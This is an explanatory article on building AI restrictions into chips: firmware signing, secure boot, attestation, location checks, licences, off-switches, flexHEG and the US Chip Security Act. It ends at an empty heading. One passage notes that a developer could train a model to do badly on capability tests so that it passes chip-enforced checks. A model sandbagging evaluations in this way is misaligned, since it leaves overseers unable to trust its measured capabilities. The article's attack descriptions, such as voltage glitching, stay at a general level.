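# Who Should Control AI Restrictions Built into Chips

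## How a chip enforces a rule, and what its keys do

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Several proposals would build limits on AI into these chips. A limit might restrict where a chip can operate or how much training it can do, or it might stop the chip from working without a fresh licence. For instance, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that compute only while they are licensed to do so. Each limit depends on cryptographic keys, which are long secret numbers that a person or organisation uses to approve changes to a machine. Whoever holds the keys can change the limit, lift it or shut the chip off. From 2002 on, the computer industry and its critics argued over nearly the same power in personal computers, and the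 AI proposals reuse much of the technology from that dispute.

In the simplest design, the limit is part of the chip's firmware. NIST, the US standards agency, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* list GPUs among the computer parts that have their own firmware. Firmware runs before the operating system and beneath it, and a user can replace the operating system without changing the firmware, so the limit stays in place. Replacing the firmware itself would remove the limit, so enforcement depends on who can do that, which chip makers control with signatures.

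### One update, from the signer to the chip

To add or remove a rule, a chip maker's engineers write a new version of the firmware and pack it into a single file, called the image. They then compute the image's hash. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same number, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody should be able to construct another file with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

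Next the maker signs the hash. A signature scheme uses two keys, which the signer generates together: a private key, or signing key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In RSA, one of the older schemes, the public key consists of a number *n*, the product of two large primes, and an exponent *e*. The private key is another exponent, *d*, which can't be worked out without knowing the two primes. To sign a hash *h*, the signer computes *s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*, the remainder when *h*ᵈ is divided by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by computing *s*ᵉ mod *n* and comparing the result with *h*.

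For example, if *n* = 33 (3 × 11), *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a file with hash 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The check gives 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash. If someone attaches that signature to an altered file with hash 5, the check still gives 4, so the file fails. Anyone can factor 33, so real keys are hundreds of digits long. Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.

The signed image now travels to the device, together with some signed information about it. According to Arm, the processor designer, this names the device that the image is for and gives the image's hash, any dependencies, and data to prevent a return to an older version. What should happen on arrival is the subject of guidance for server makers by Regenscheid (2014), in *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, written for NIST. (The BIOS is the firmware that starts a computer.) A small combination of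 hardware and firmware, the root of trust for update, does the work:

1. It copies the image into memory that nothing else in the machine can write to.
2. It looks up the signer's public key in its own protected store. To save space the store may hold only a hash of the key. In that case the update brings the key along, and the root of trust hashes it and looks for a match.
3. It checks the signature. If the check fails, the old firmware stays where it is.
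4. If the check succeeds, it writes the new image into the firmware memory and locks that memory before any other code runs.

Checking the signature is not enough, because old versions have valid signatures too. If version 3 had a flaw that let users escape a rule, and version 4 fixed it, a user could escape again by reinstalling version 3. Rollback protection prevents this. For example, the device might accept only an image with a higher version number than the installed one. The device must then store that number where nobody can lower it. O'Gara and colleagues discuss monotonic counters, components whose value can only rise and is kept without power. Such a counter can be built by burning a tiny fuse in the chip for each step, but this is practical only for events as rare as a new licence.

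Regenscheid also distinguishes authenticating an update, which shows where the image came from (typically the manufacturer), from authorising it, which is permission to install it and typically belongs to the server's administrator. The administrator can refuse a genuine update but cannot substitute a homemade one. Administrators may, however, get the power to switch off rollback protection. A server may also have an optional "secure local update", which lets an administrator who is physically present install firmware with no signature check, for instance to rescue a machine with corrupted firmware. Both provisions are reasonable when the danger is an intruder on the network, but either one defeats a rule meant to restrain the administrator's own employer.

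### Secure boot

Checking a firmware image only at installation leaves a gap, since somebody might alter the stored copy afterwards. Secure boot closes most of that gap by checking signatures every time the device starts. Each stage of startup verifies the next before handing over control, forming what engineers call a chain of trust.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 GPU, describes how this AI chip checks its firmware at startup. A small security processor on the chip starts first, running code from read-only memory that authenticates the processor's own firmware. The driver on the host computer then passes it the firmware for the GPU's control processor in two parts. The security processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first part and lets it run, and the first part verifies the second. The control processor starts only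 after both parts have been verified. Much of the design is proprietary, so the paper's description is partly inferred from patents, driver code and a post by an NVIDIA engineer on a developer forum.

NVIDIA dates firmware authentication on its data-centre GPUs to the Volta generation. The Turing and Ampere generations added firmware revocation, which withdraws trust from previously accepted firmware, and Hopper put the root of trust on the chip itself. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), only firmware signed by NVIDIA can run during start-up on Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. Widely used AI chips therefore already have the signature check that the AI proposals need, and a single company holds the signing key. But secure boot establishes only who signed the firmware, so firmware signed by NVIDIA passes whether or not it limits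 training.

### Attestation

Secure boot happens inside the machine, where a distant regulator or customer cannot see it. Remote attestation gives them a signed statement of what the machine is running. The standard example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the motherboards of personal computers. According to *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013), its designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made it a passive chip that only responds to commands from the computer's software.

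The process begins with measurement, which simply means hashing a piece of software before running it. The results go into special registers in the TPM, the platform configuration registers or PCRs. No software can set a PCR directly. It can only "extend" one, and the TPM then computes

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement),

where ‖ means that the two numbers are joined end to end. If the register starts at 0 and the computer loads firmware with hash *m₁* and then a boot loader with hash *m₂*, the register ends at hash(hash(0 ‖ *m₁*) ‖ *m₂*). The final value depends on every item and on the order. A malicious boot loader changes *m₂*, and nothing that runs later can steer the register back to the expected value, because that would mean finding an input to fit a chosen hash. The weak point is the very first piece of code, which has nothing before it to measure it. Osborn and Challener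 therefore want that code completely write-protected.

This procedure is called measured boot. Unlike secure boot, which blocks unfamiliar code, measured boot lets it run and leaves a record that nobody can erase without restarting the machine.

To obtain the record, a remote server sends the computer a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The TPM hashes the nonce together with its PCR values and signs the result with an identity key reserved for this purpose. The server verifies the signature with the matching public key and compares the values with the ones it expects. Because the nonce is new each time, a computer whose software has changed cannot reuse an answer from before the change.

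A valid signature proves only that *some* key made it, so the server also needs to know that the key lives in genuine hardware and not in a program that imitates a TPM. The manufacturer vouches for this. On the H100, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the attestation reports. A chain of five certificates, each a signed statement about the next key down, connects the report to a root certificate that NVIDIA signed itself. The verifier checks the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests the report, which has room for 64 measurements, and compares its measurements with reference values from another NVIDIA service. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the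 expected state.

Attestation can show that software is what was expected, but not that it is safe. *Trusted Computing*, Schoen's 2003 analysis for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that a hash can be used to distinguish one program from another, or an altered copy from the original, but not to judge whether either is good. That judgment comes from outside the chip. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document from the internet's main standards body, separates three roles: the attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence under a policy, and the relying party (such as a bank deciding whether to transact with another computer) acts on the result. A policy could exclude machines infected by a virus or machines whose owners have removed a limit, and the hardware would work the same way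 in both cases.

### Sealed storage, protected memory and enclosures

The PCRs also allow sealed storage, in which a computer encrypts data so that only a particular machine running particular software can decrypt it. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption can tie its key to the TPM this way, so if malware changes the boot loader, the PCR values change and the disk stays locked. Schoen gives the example of a private diary. A virus might copy the encrypted file and send it to strangers, but their computers could not open it, and neither could a doctored version of the diary program on the owner's own computer. The file would also stay locked if the owner changed the program on purpose.

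Sealed storage protects data at rest, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects data and code while the processor is working on them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines a TEE as a hardware-enforced isolation boundary in which the hardware encrypts protected memory with keys that the host's operating system never possesses. This lets a cloud company run a customer's program without being able to read the customer's data. On NVIDIA's chips, the boundary can include the GPU and its links to other chips, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation chain has been verified. For AI limits, a TEE could run the code that counts a chip's operations where the operator can't access it. O'Gara and colleagues caution that the physical security of existing TEEs was not designed for an untrusted operator with unlimited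 private access to the machine.

An attacker who can open the package might read out the chip's private key and use it to sign false reports, or might disable the part that enforces the rule. O'Gara and colleagues define several grades of defence. A *tamper-evident* enclosure doesn't prevent intrusion, but it lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that someone has been inside. A *tamper-responsive* one (they write "tamper-respondent") detects the intrusion and responds, typically by deleting keys. It could erase the key that the GPU needs to start, a step known as zeroization that some commercial security modules already use. Other ideas would physically destroy the circuits, for example with a film of nanothermite on the silicon that burns them when a sensor trips.

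Whether tamper evidence or tamper response is better depends on whether inspectors can get in. Tamper evidence is of little use if they can never enter the data centre. A tamper-responsive enclosure works without visits, but its sensors generally need power even while the chip is in transit, and even a low rate of false alarms becomes a nuisance across thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the term "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker can defeat, and they treat that level of protection for AI chips as a research problem.

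### Trusted computing, and the missing keyholder

Most of these parts came together in trusted computing, an industry programme to add security hardware to ordinary PCs. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft were among the companies that formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999. Its successor from 2003, the Trusted Computing Group, still maintains the TPM specification, and the latest version of its *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026. In June 2002 Microsoft announced that it was planning software to use this hardware, code-named Palladium, and the next January it renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). Microsoft described four features, two of which were sealed storage and remote attestation. The third, memory curtaining, would stop programs, and even the operating system, from reading another program's protected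 memory. The fourth, secure input and output, would give a program a private path from the keyboard and to the screen that keystroke-recording software couldn't reach. Microsoft never shipped the full design, though BitLocker came out of it.

Schoen thought the features were useful but objected to one consequence. The attestation design did not distinguish between software that protects a computer's owner and software that protects the computer against its owner, so it sometimes treated the owner as an attacker. Schoen wanted the owner's wishes to prevail, an idea that became known as owner override. That idea is attractive for protecting a diary or a bank account, but a limit on AI is meant to restrain the owner. If the owners of AI chips held the signing key, any of them could approve a version of the firmware without the limit, and it would bind only those who chose to keep it. For the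 limit to bind every owner, someone else has to hold the key.

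## Which AI restrictions would be put into chips

The keyholder's power depends on what the chip uses the key for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible constraints into verification, rules and discretionary enforcement.

Under *verification*, the chip reports information about itself or its work, such as where it is or how many operations went into a model, but it restricts nothing. If the report is bad or missing, people have to impose any consequences. For example, a regulator might fine the owner, or the manufacturer might stop selling to it. Under a *ruleset*, the chip enforces rules on its own user. If the rules cap the size of a training run, the chip stops at the cap without anyone having to decide at that moment. Under *discretionary control*, an authority decides case by case whether a given chip may run, and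 it can refuse for reasons not written down in advance.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips in Malaysia and the authority mistakenly suspects it of wrongdoing. If the chips only report, the company can let an inspector in, and the chips keep running during the dispute. If the chips enforce a ruleset, the company could have read the rules before buying and planned accordingly. If the authority has discretionary control, it may stop the chips before the company can contest the suspicion.

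### Location verification

The most modest proposal would have chips report where they are. US export rules bar the most advanced AI chips from China, but smugglers get around the rules. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place, called a trusted landmark, sends the chip a nonce (a number used only once). The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took.

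A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 km from the landmark for each millisecond the round trip takes. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500 km. With a landmark in Singapore, either figure rules out all of mainland China. Congestion and detours can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler in China could have a computer in Singapore forward the ping, but this wouldn't help because the key that must sign the reply is in China. The smuggler would have to copy the key out of the chip, so the check is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key.

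Measuring a chip's distance from several landmarks gives overlapping circles that narrow down its location. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose *Tracking AI Chips* examines location checks as a tool for enforcing export controls, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres. A location check also can't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company is renting time on it.

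Petrie and colleagues describe a stronger version, usually called geofencing, in which a chip stops working if it cannot verify that it is near a trusted landmark. They class location restrictions as discretionary, although geofencing looks like a rule because the permitted area is fixed in advance. The classification makes sense because the chip needs answers from the landmarks, so whoever runs them can stop the chip by switching them off.

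### Offline licensing

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to keep running at full speed. If the licence expires without renewal, the chip slows down or stops. Engineers call this mechanism a dead man's switch. A remote shutdown signal would be less dependable because, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, it cannot reliably reach a chip that sits in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. A smuggler could block the signal by unplugging the network cable.

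The licence is a short file that the owner can carry to the chip on a memory stick, so the scheme works offline. When the old licence is running out, the chip produces a request containing its identity and a nonce, a number used only once, so that the owner cannot reuse an earlier licence. The authority signs a licence for that request. The firmware checks the signature with the authority's public key, which it stores, and lets the chip run for another period.

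*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that modified firmware might make existing chips depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. This restriction could arrive sooner than any that needs new hardware. The chip's designer would have to cooperate, since secure boot accepts only firmware the designer has signed.

Firmware-based licensing is vulnerable to physical attack. An attacker can replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment secure boot checks the signature. On a chip without protection against such glitches, the check can wrongly succeed, and the chip then runs firmware that doesn't require a licence.

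Petrie and Aarne also suggest tying licences to verification. Auditors would receive evidence of how a company had used its chips, and the company would get its next licence only if the evidence showed that it had kept its promises. Software that can only report use and firmware that can only let a licence expire would together enforce a rule that neither could enforce alone. To the chips' owner, this would feel like a ruleset as long as the authority was fair. But it is discretionary control, because the chip has no record of the promises and an authority that disliked the company could withhold the licence even after a perfect audit.

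### Embedded off-switches

Firmware licensing depends on one check in one place. Petrie's embedded off-switch would put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip, and each would demand its own licence. A block carries out some simple task that the chip can't do without, such as sending packets of data left or right according to their address. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it does nothing.
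2. The block generates a 128-bit random nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block performs lowers the allowance by one. At zero it stops, and the chip's results become faulty.

To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A voltage glitch that works on one block will probably fail on many of the others. Cutting and rewiring the circuits with an ion beam would take thousands of precise edits per chip, and the most common ion-beam tools cannot resolve parts as small as those in a modern AI chip. The blocks contain only the public key, so an attacker could not steal a secret from them. Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use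 of 10,000 chips or more, for instance by a clandestine project with a billion dollars, so unlocking a single chip in a laboratory would not defeat the design.

The cost in silicon is small. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. Repeated nonces are not a practical worry either. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use 3.65 × 10¹² licences. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old ones is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie's figure is ten times higher because of a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

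A future quantum computer might forge the signatures, so Petrie would mix in blocks of other designs, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits. Each request specifies 50 of them, and the licence has to contain those bits. After 100 licences, somebody who had kept copies would know at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. They would know about 25 of the next 50 and have to guess the rest, which takes around 2²⁵, or 34 million, attempts. If the block allows one attempt a second, guessing one licence would take about a year.

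The off-switch has no access to what the chip is computing. A block counts its own operations and checks a signature, while decisions about who should get a licence are made elsewhere. Petrie does not discuss those decisions, except to name domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement as possible authorisers.

Petrie would build the public key into the chip's circuitry during manufacture, so that nobody can alter it by accident or on purpose. This means that changing the chip can never replace whoever holds the matching private key. Anyone who steals that private key can license any chip it covers. If every copy of it is destroyed, those chips stop for good once their allowances run out. Petrie suggests using separate keys for separate batches of chips and keeping several backups in different places.

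### FlexHEG

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues base on an idea of David Dalrymple's. It can support all three kinds of constraint because a programmable computer, called the guarantee processor, controls the AI chip. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can access all the data and instructions that go in or out. It can encrypt them, sign statements about them or block them. A secure enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor, and responds to tampering by wiping their keys. It may also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this destructive mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

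How strong the enclosure must be depends on the kind of constraint. According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is enough for verification, because the verifier could stop trusting reports from a chip that showed signs of tampering. To enforce a promise about the future, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker gets through. An owner who has promised never to train above a certain size might later break the promise openly, and evidence of tampering would not stop them.

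The guarantee processor can work without a ruleset, in which case it only makes statements that the user wants to make or that an authority asks for. If it has a ruleset, it enforces those rules, and a group of keyholders can update them. The keyholders might be just the owner or several states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update about every three months, to fix security flaws and bring in new rules, and that the guarantee processor would block any chip that missed one.

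Compulsory updates blur the line between a ruleset and discretionary control, because each update is in effect a licence to operate the chip. Even if the rules are mild and fixed, the people who sign the updates could stop every chip by signing nothing for three months. If they can prepare updates for particular chips, they could also stop one company's chips and leave its rival's running. A ruleset stays distinct from discretionary control only if the chip keeps working under the old rules when no new ones arrive.

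### Counting operations

The most discussed rule is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of these operations occur in matrix multiplications, where they are easy to count. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations, or 2 × 10¹² when *n* is 10,000. A guarantee processor with access to the instructions could add up these counts.

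Each guarantee processor covers only one chip or a few, while a large training run uses many thousands. A developer could therefore describe one big run as a hundred unrelated small ones. To prevent this, the processors have to detect which chips are exchanging data, which they can do because all the traffic passes through them. They send each other signed counts and combine them into a single statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. The exact number and the details of the model stay private.

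A cap on its own is easy to evade. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations. A developer could train up to the limit, export the half-trained model and bring it back as if it were new data, whereupon the count starts again from zero. One remedy is to make the chips wait before they use any imported data, say for three months. A run of 10²⁷ operations then has to be split into ten parts, each starting with an import and a wait:

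10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁶ = 10 restarts, and 10 × 3 months = 30 months.

This total includes a wait before the first part, since its training data also comes from outside. If the first part could start at once, the waits would add up to 27 months. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so computing the ten parts adds about nine and a half months. The rule therefore extends a run of under ten months to more than three years. Dividing the work among ten clusters would not help much, because they could exchange results only once every three months.

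The delay would also affect honest users. A question typed into a chatbot is imported data, and users won't wait three months for an answer. The rule would therefore need an exemption for small imports, with a limit low enough to prevent anyone from smuggling in a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Someone could import it over three months at about 250 kilobytes a second, and a busy chatbot service could easily receive more data than that in ordinary questions. So the rule would have to treat chips that answer questions differently from chips that train models, for instance by preventing the first group from training at all. The guarantee processor would have to tell the two kinds of work apart.

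### Can a chip restrict what an AI does?

Counting operations falls short of restricting "AI behaviour", a phrase that suggests more control than a chip can provide. The guarantee processor has access to computations, but the harm often comes from what people do with the results. The same model can use the same kind of arithmetic to explain a software flaw to an engineer who will repair it or to a thief who will exploit it.

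Petrie and colleagues imagine a rule under which chips regularly test a model's capabilities during training and stop if its score passes a threshold. But they concede that a developer might train the model to do badly on the test, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. The guarantee processor might look for signs of such training, but they think it would be hard to do this while keeping the developer's work private. They also doubt that anyone could list every dangerous capability in advance. Restrictions on military systems might not last, because an army could swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war broke out. They also accept that flexHEGs could govern only frontier AI.

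The feasible rules are those that a program inside the enclosure can check. The program can check how many operations a run has used, which other chips took part, whether the licence is current, and whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are encrypted before they leave. It can also make sure that another program runs. In what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, a developer encrypts a model so that only particular flexHEG devices can decrypt it, and those devices run it only with certain safeguards, such as a filter on its answers. This is the closest the proposal comes to restricting behaviour. The chip guarantees that the filter is running, but how much harm the filter prevents depends on the people who wrote it.

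A compute cap is also a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Developers find ways to get more capability out of each operation, so a cap that is sensible one year may be too loose a few years later. This is the main argument for making the rules updatable, which means someone has to control the updates.

### What exists now

The parts that check signatures and attest to software are already in NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The guarantee processor and its enclosure are further off. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that chips with it built in would displace older chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Adding parts to finished chips would be quicker but less secure.

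Location verification is the furthest along. NVIDIA introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, audits customers, they use the tool to show the identity and location of their chips. The tool estimates location from data about the servers and from delays in communication, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free and open source.

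NVIDIA said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that the company did not give a total for comparison or say when the requirement would start or what would happen to customers who declined. The tool relies on attestation that works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on older chips. It is verification in the sense used here, and the pressure on customers comes from NVIDIA's terms of sale.

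NVIDIA has been much less willing to accept anything that could stop a chip. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would make location checks a legal requirement. Its early text, on the site of the House Select Committee on China, defined a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, which would cover both a location check and an off-switch. Critics at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that the bill would have the Commerce Department assess further mechanisms, including ones that inspect a chip's work, slow the chip down or switch it off.

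The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill's tracking page on wtfvote.us. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, gave a different account in a November interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled that NVIDIA's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account deserves some caution,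 but less than three weeks later NVIDIA made its own tracking tool compulsory for a class of customers.

The committee's version lists examples of chip security mechanisms. One of them, periodic inspection of the place where the chips are supposed to be, requires no change to the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complains that inspections at regular intervals give smugglers time to move chips, and that the deadline for the basic requirement had been extended from 180 days after enactment to a year.

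On 28 June 2026, Huizenga filed a further version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. It is less strict in places. The March text required exported chips to have a mechanism that could reliably verify whether they had been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires one only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce would make after a study. The March text also required a rule on reporting suspicious chips to the government, while the June text says that the final rule "may include" one. Inspections remain on the list of mechanisms, along with attestations by trusted companies and ping-based location checks. The mechanisms would apply to exported data-centre chips, and Commerce could keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it.

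The June text keeps a clause on kill switches, which says that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Act therefore does not oblige Commerce to demand an off-switch, but it does not plainly prevent Commerce from choosing to demand one, and it does not stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily. Supporters read the clause as a ban, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* maintains that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The distinction could matter later, because the same text tells Commerce to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, with a first report due within two years, and lets it require enhanced mechanisms afterwards. An operating licence is one way of preventing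 unauthorised use. A court might well decide that the kill-switch clause rules it out, but the drafters could have settled the matter by writing that the Secretary may not require such mechanisms.

By late 2026 the bill's fate was tied to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in it. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 4 December the final text was still expected within days, so it was not yet known whether the kill-switch clause would survive, or in what wording.

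## The separate powers that come with holding the keys

A chip can check different signatures for different purposes, and different parties can hold the matching private keys, so one chip can have several keyholders with different powers. A body that can stop a chip, for example, may be unable to change its rules. The powers that matter for AI restrictions are signing new rules, renewing the licence that keeps a chip running, certifying that a chip is genuine, patching flaws and revoking compromised chips, and naming the next keyholders.

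Suppose a chip caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations. Whoever can *sign new rules* can raise, lower or remove the cap. The chip's owner will gladly install a higher cap, but can ignore a lower one unless something forces the chip to adopt it, such as a deadline after which the old rules stop working. So a party with only this power can loosen a chip's limits more easily than tighten them, and a stolen rule-signing key is most useful to somebody who wants to remove the limits.

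The power to *renew the licence* adds a way to compel the chip's owner. Its holder can't change the cap, but can let the chip stop working unless the owner pays a fee or installs a lower cap that somebody else has signed.

*Certifying* a chip means signing a statement that a particular key belongs to genuine hardware. A dishonest certifier could abuse this power without changing the rules inside any chip. It could issue a certificate to a program that imitates a chip, and the program could then falsely report that a company had stayed under the cap. It could also deny a certificate to a real chip, and nobody would then have reason to believe that chip's reports.

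A patch is new firmware that repairs a flaw, and a revocation is a signed notice that a chip, a certificate or a version of the firmware should no longer be trusted. Whoever controls *patching and revoking* can leave a known flaw open or list a sound chip as compromised. The power to patch often includes the power to change the rules. If one signature covers all of a chip's firmware, whoever can repair the firmware can also rewrite the cap inside it, and the chip's owner may not be able to tell whether a file labelled "security update" fixes a flaw or changes the cap.

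Finally, somebody may be able to *name the next keyholders* by changing the list of public keys that the chip accepts. That party can replace the other keyholders with itself, so this power includes all the others. Nobody has this power in some designs, such as Petrie's embedded off-switch, which has its public key built into the circuitry.

### The key hierarchy on a PC

The PC is the best-documented case of these powers in separate hands. The Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) is the industry standard for the firmware that starts a PC, and UEFI Secure Boot is its version of the start-up check. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys. The holder of the single platform key, at the top, can sign changes to the set of one or more key-exchange keys (KEKs). KEK holders can sign changes to two lists of certificates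 and hashes. The allow list, or DB, identifies software that may run at start-up. The deny list, or DBX, identifies software that may not, and it takes precedence over the allow list.

The PC maker normally owns the platform key, and the KEKs usually include one from the maker and one from Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), anyone with a KEK can update both lists. Microsoft and the maker therefore don't need each other's consent to make changes. In its instructions to PC makers, Microsoft requires them to include its key so that it can later approve new operating systems or block bad software.

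If researchers find a flaw in an old boot loader, for instance, Microsoft can block the loader without the PC maker's involvement. Microsoft puts the loader's hash in an update to the deny list and signs the update with the private half of its KEK. The PC's firmware checks the signature and adds the hash. The next time the machine starts, the firmware refuses to run that loader, even though its signer's certificate is still on the allow list.

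Microsoft also decides much of what gets onto the allow list in practice, because one of its certificates on that list covers boot software by other companies. Linux distributors rely on this certificate to run Shim, a small program that starts first and then checks the rest of Linux against a further list, the Machine Owner Keys. Distributors can add their own certificates to that list without asking Microsoft or the PC maker, but they still need Microsoft to sign Shim.

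Owners can still enrol different keys or switch Secure Boot off in the firmware menus. Microsoft instructs the maker to lock the firmware before sale against all changes except properly signed updates and those a physically present user makes in these menus. The NSA recommends customised keys for organisations that want tighter control, but adds that most owners are content with Microsoft's decisions.

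### The same powers in AI chips

NVIDIA holds nearly all of these powers over its current data-centre GPUs. It signs the firmware and runs the whole attestation system, including revocation. The GPUs need no operating licence. A GPU can keep computing after NVIDIA revokes its certificate, and the consequences come from customers who check the certificate and decline to trust the machine. A PC, by contrast, blocks revoked software itself once the entry reaches its deny list.

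FlexHEG would divide the powers. Petrie and Aarne want the rules to change if and only if enough parties named in advance approve. Different kinds of update could need different approvers, and an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. Whoever approves changes to those rules can name the next keyholders, so a design that lets the approvers of ordinary updates make such changes gives them all the powers.

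Some of the power would also stay with the chip makers. The AI chip behind the guarantee processor would still run its manufacturer's own firmware, and other companies sign the firmware of other components on the same board. This matters less if the guarantee processor controls the chip's data, because the rules then don't rely on that firmware. Someone, presumably the manufacturer of the guarantee processor, must still certify it. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote on each decision, but note that adding suppliers may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

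| Power | PC with UEFI Secure Boot | NVIDIA data-centre GPU (Hopper, Blackwell) | Proposed flexHEG chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing new rules | Microsoft or the PC maker, each with a KEK | NVIDIA, through signed firmware | Enough of the parties named in advance |
| Renewing a licence | Nobody; the PC needs none | Nobody; the GPU needs none | Whoever signs compulsory updates, or a separate licensing authority |
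| Certifying the hardware | The maker of the TPM | NVIDIA | Presumably the maker of the guarantee processor |
| Patching and revoking | The PC maker for firmware; mostly Microsoft for boot software and the deny list | NVIDIA | The named parties for the guarantee processor; component makers for their own firmware |
| Naming the next keyholders | The PC maker, with the platform key; also the owner, in the firmware menus | NVIDIA, at least for new chips | The named parties, if the update rules allow it |
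| Can the owner enrol a key? | Usually | No | Only if the update rules provide for it |

### The maker's list and the owner's list

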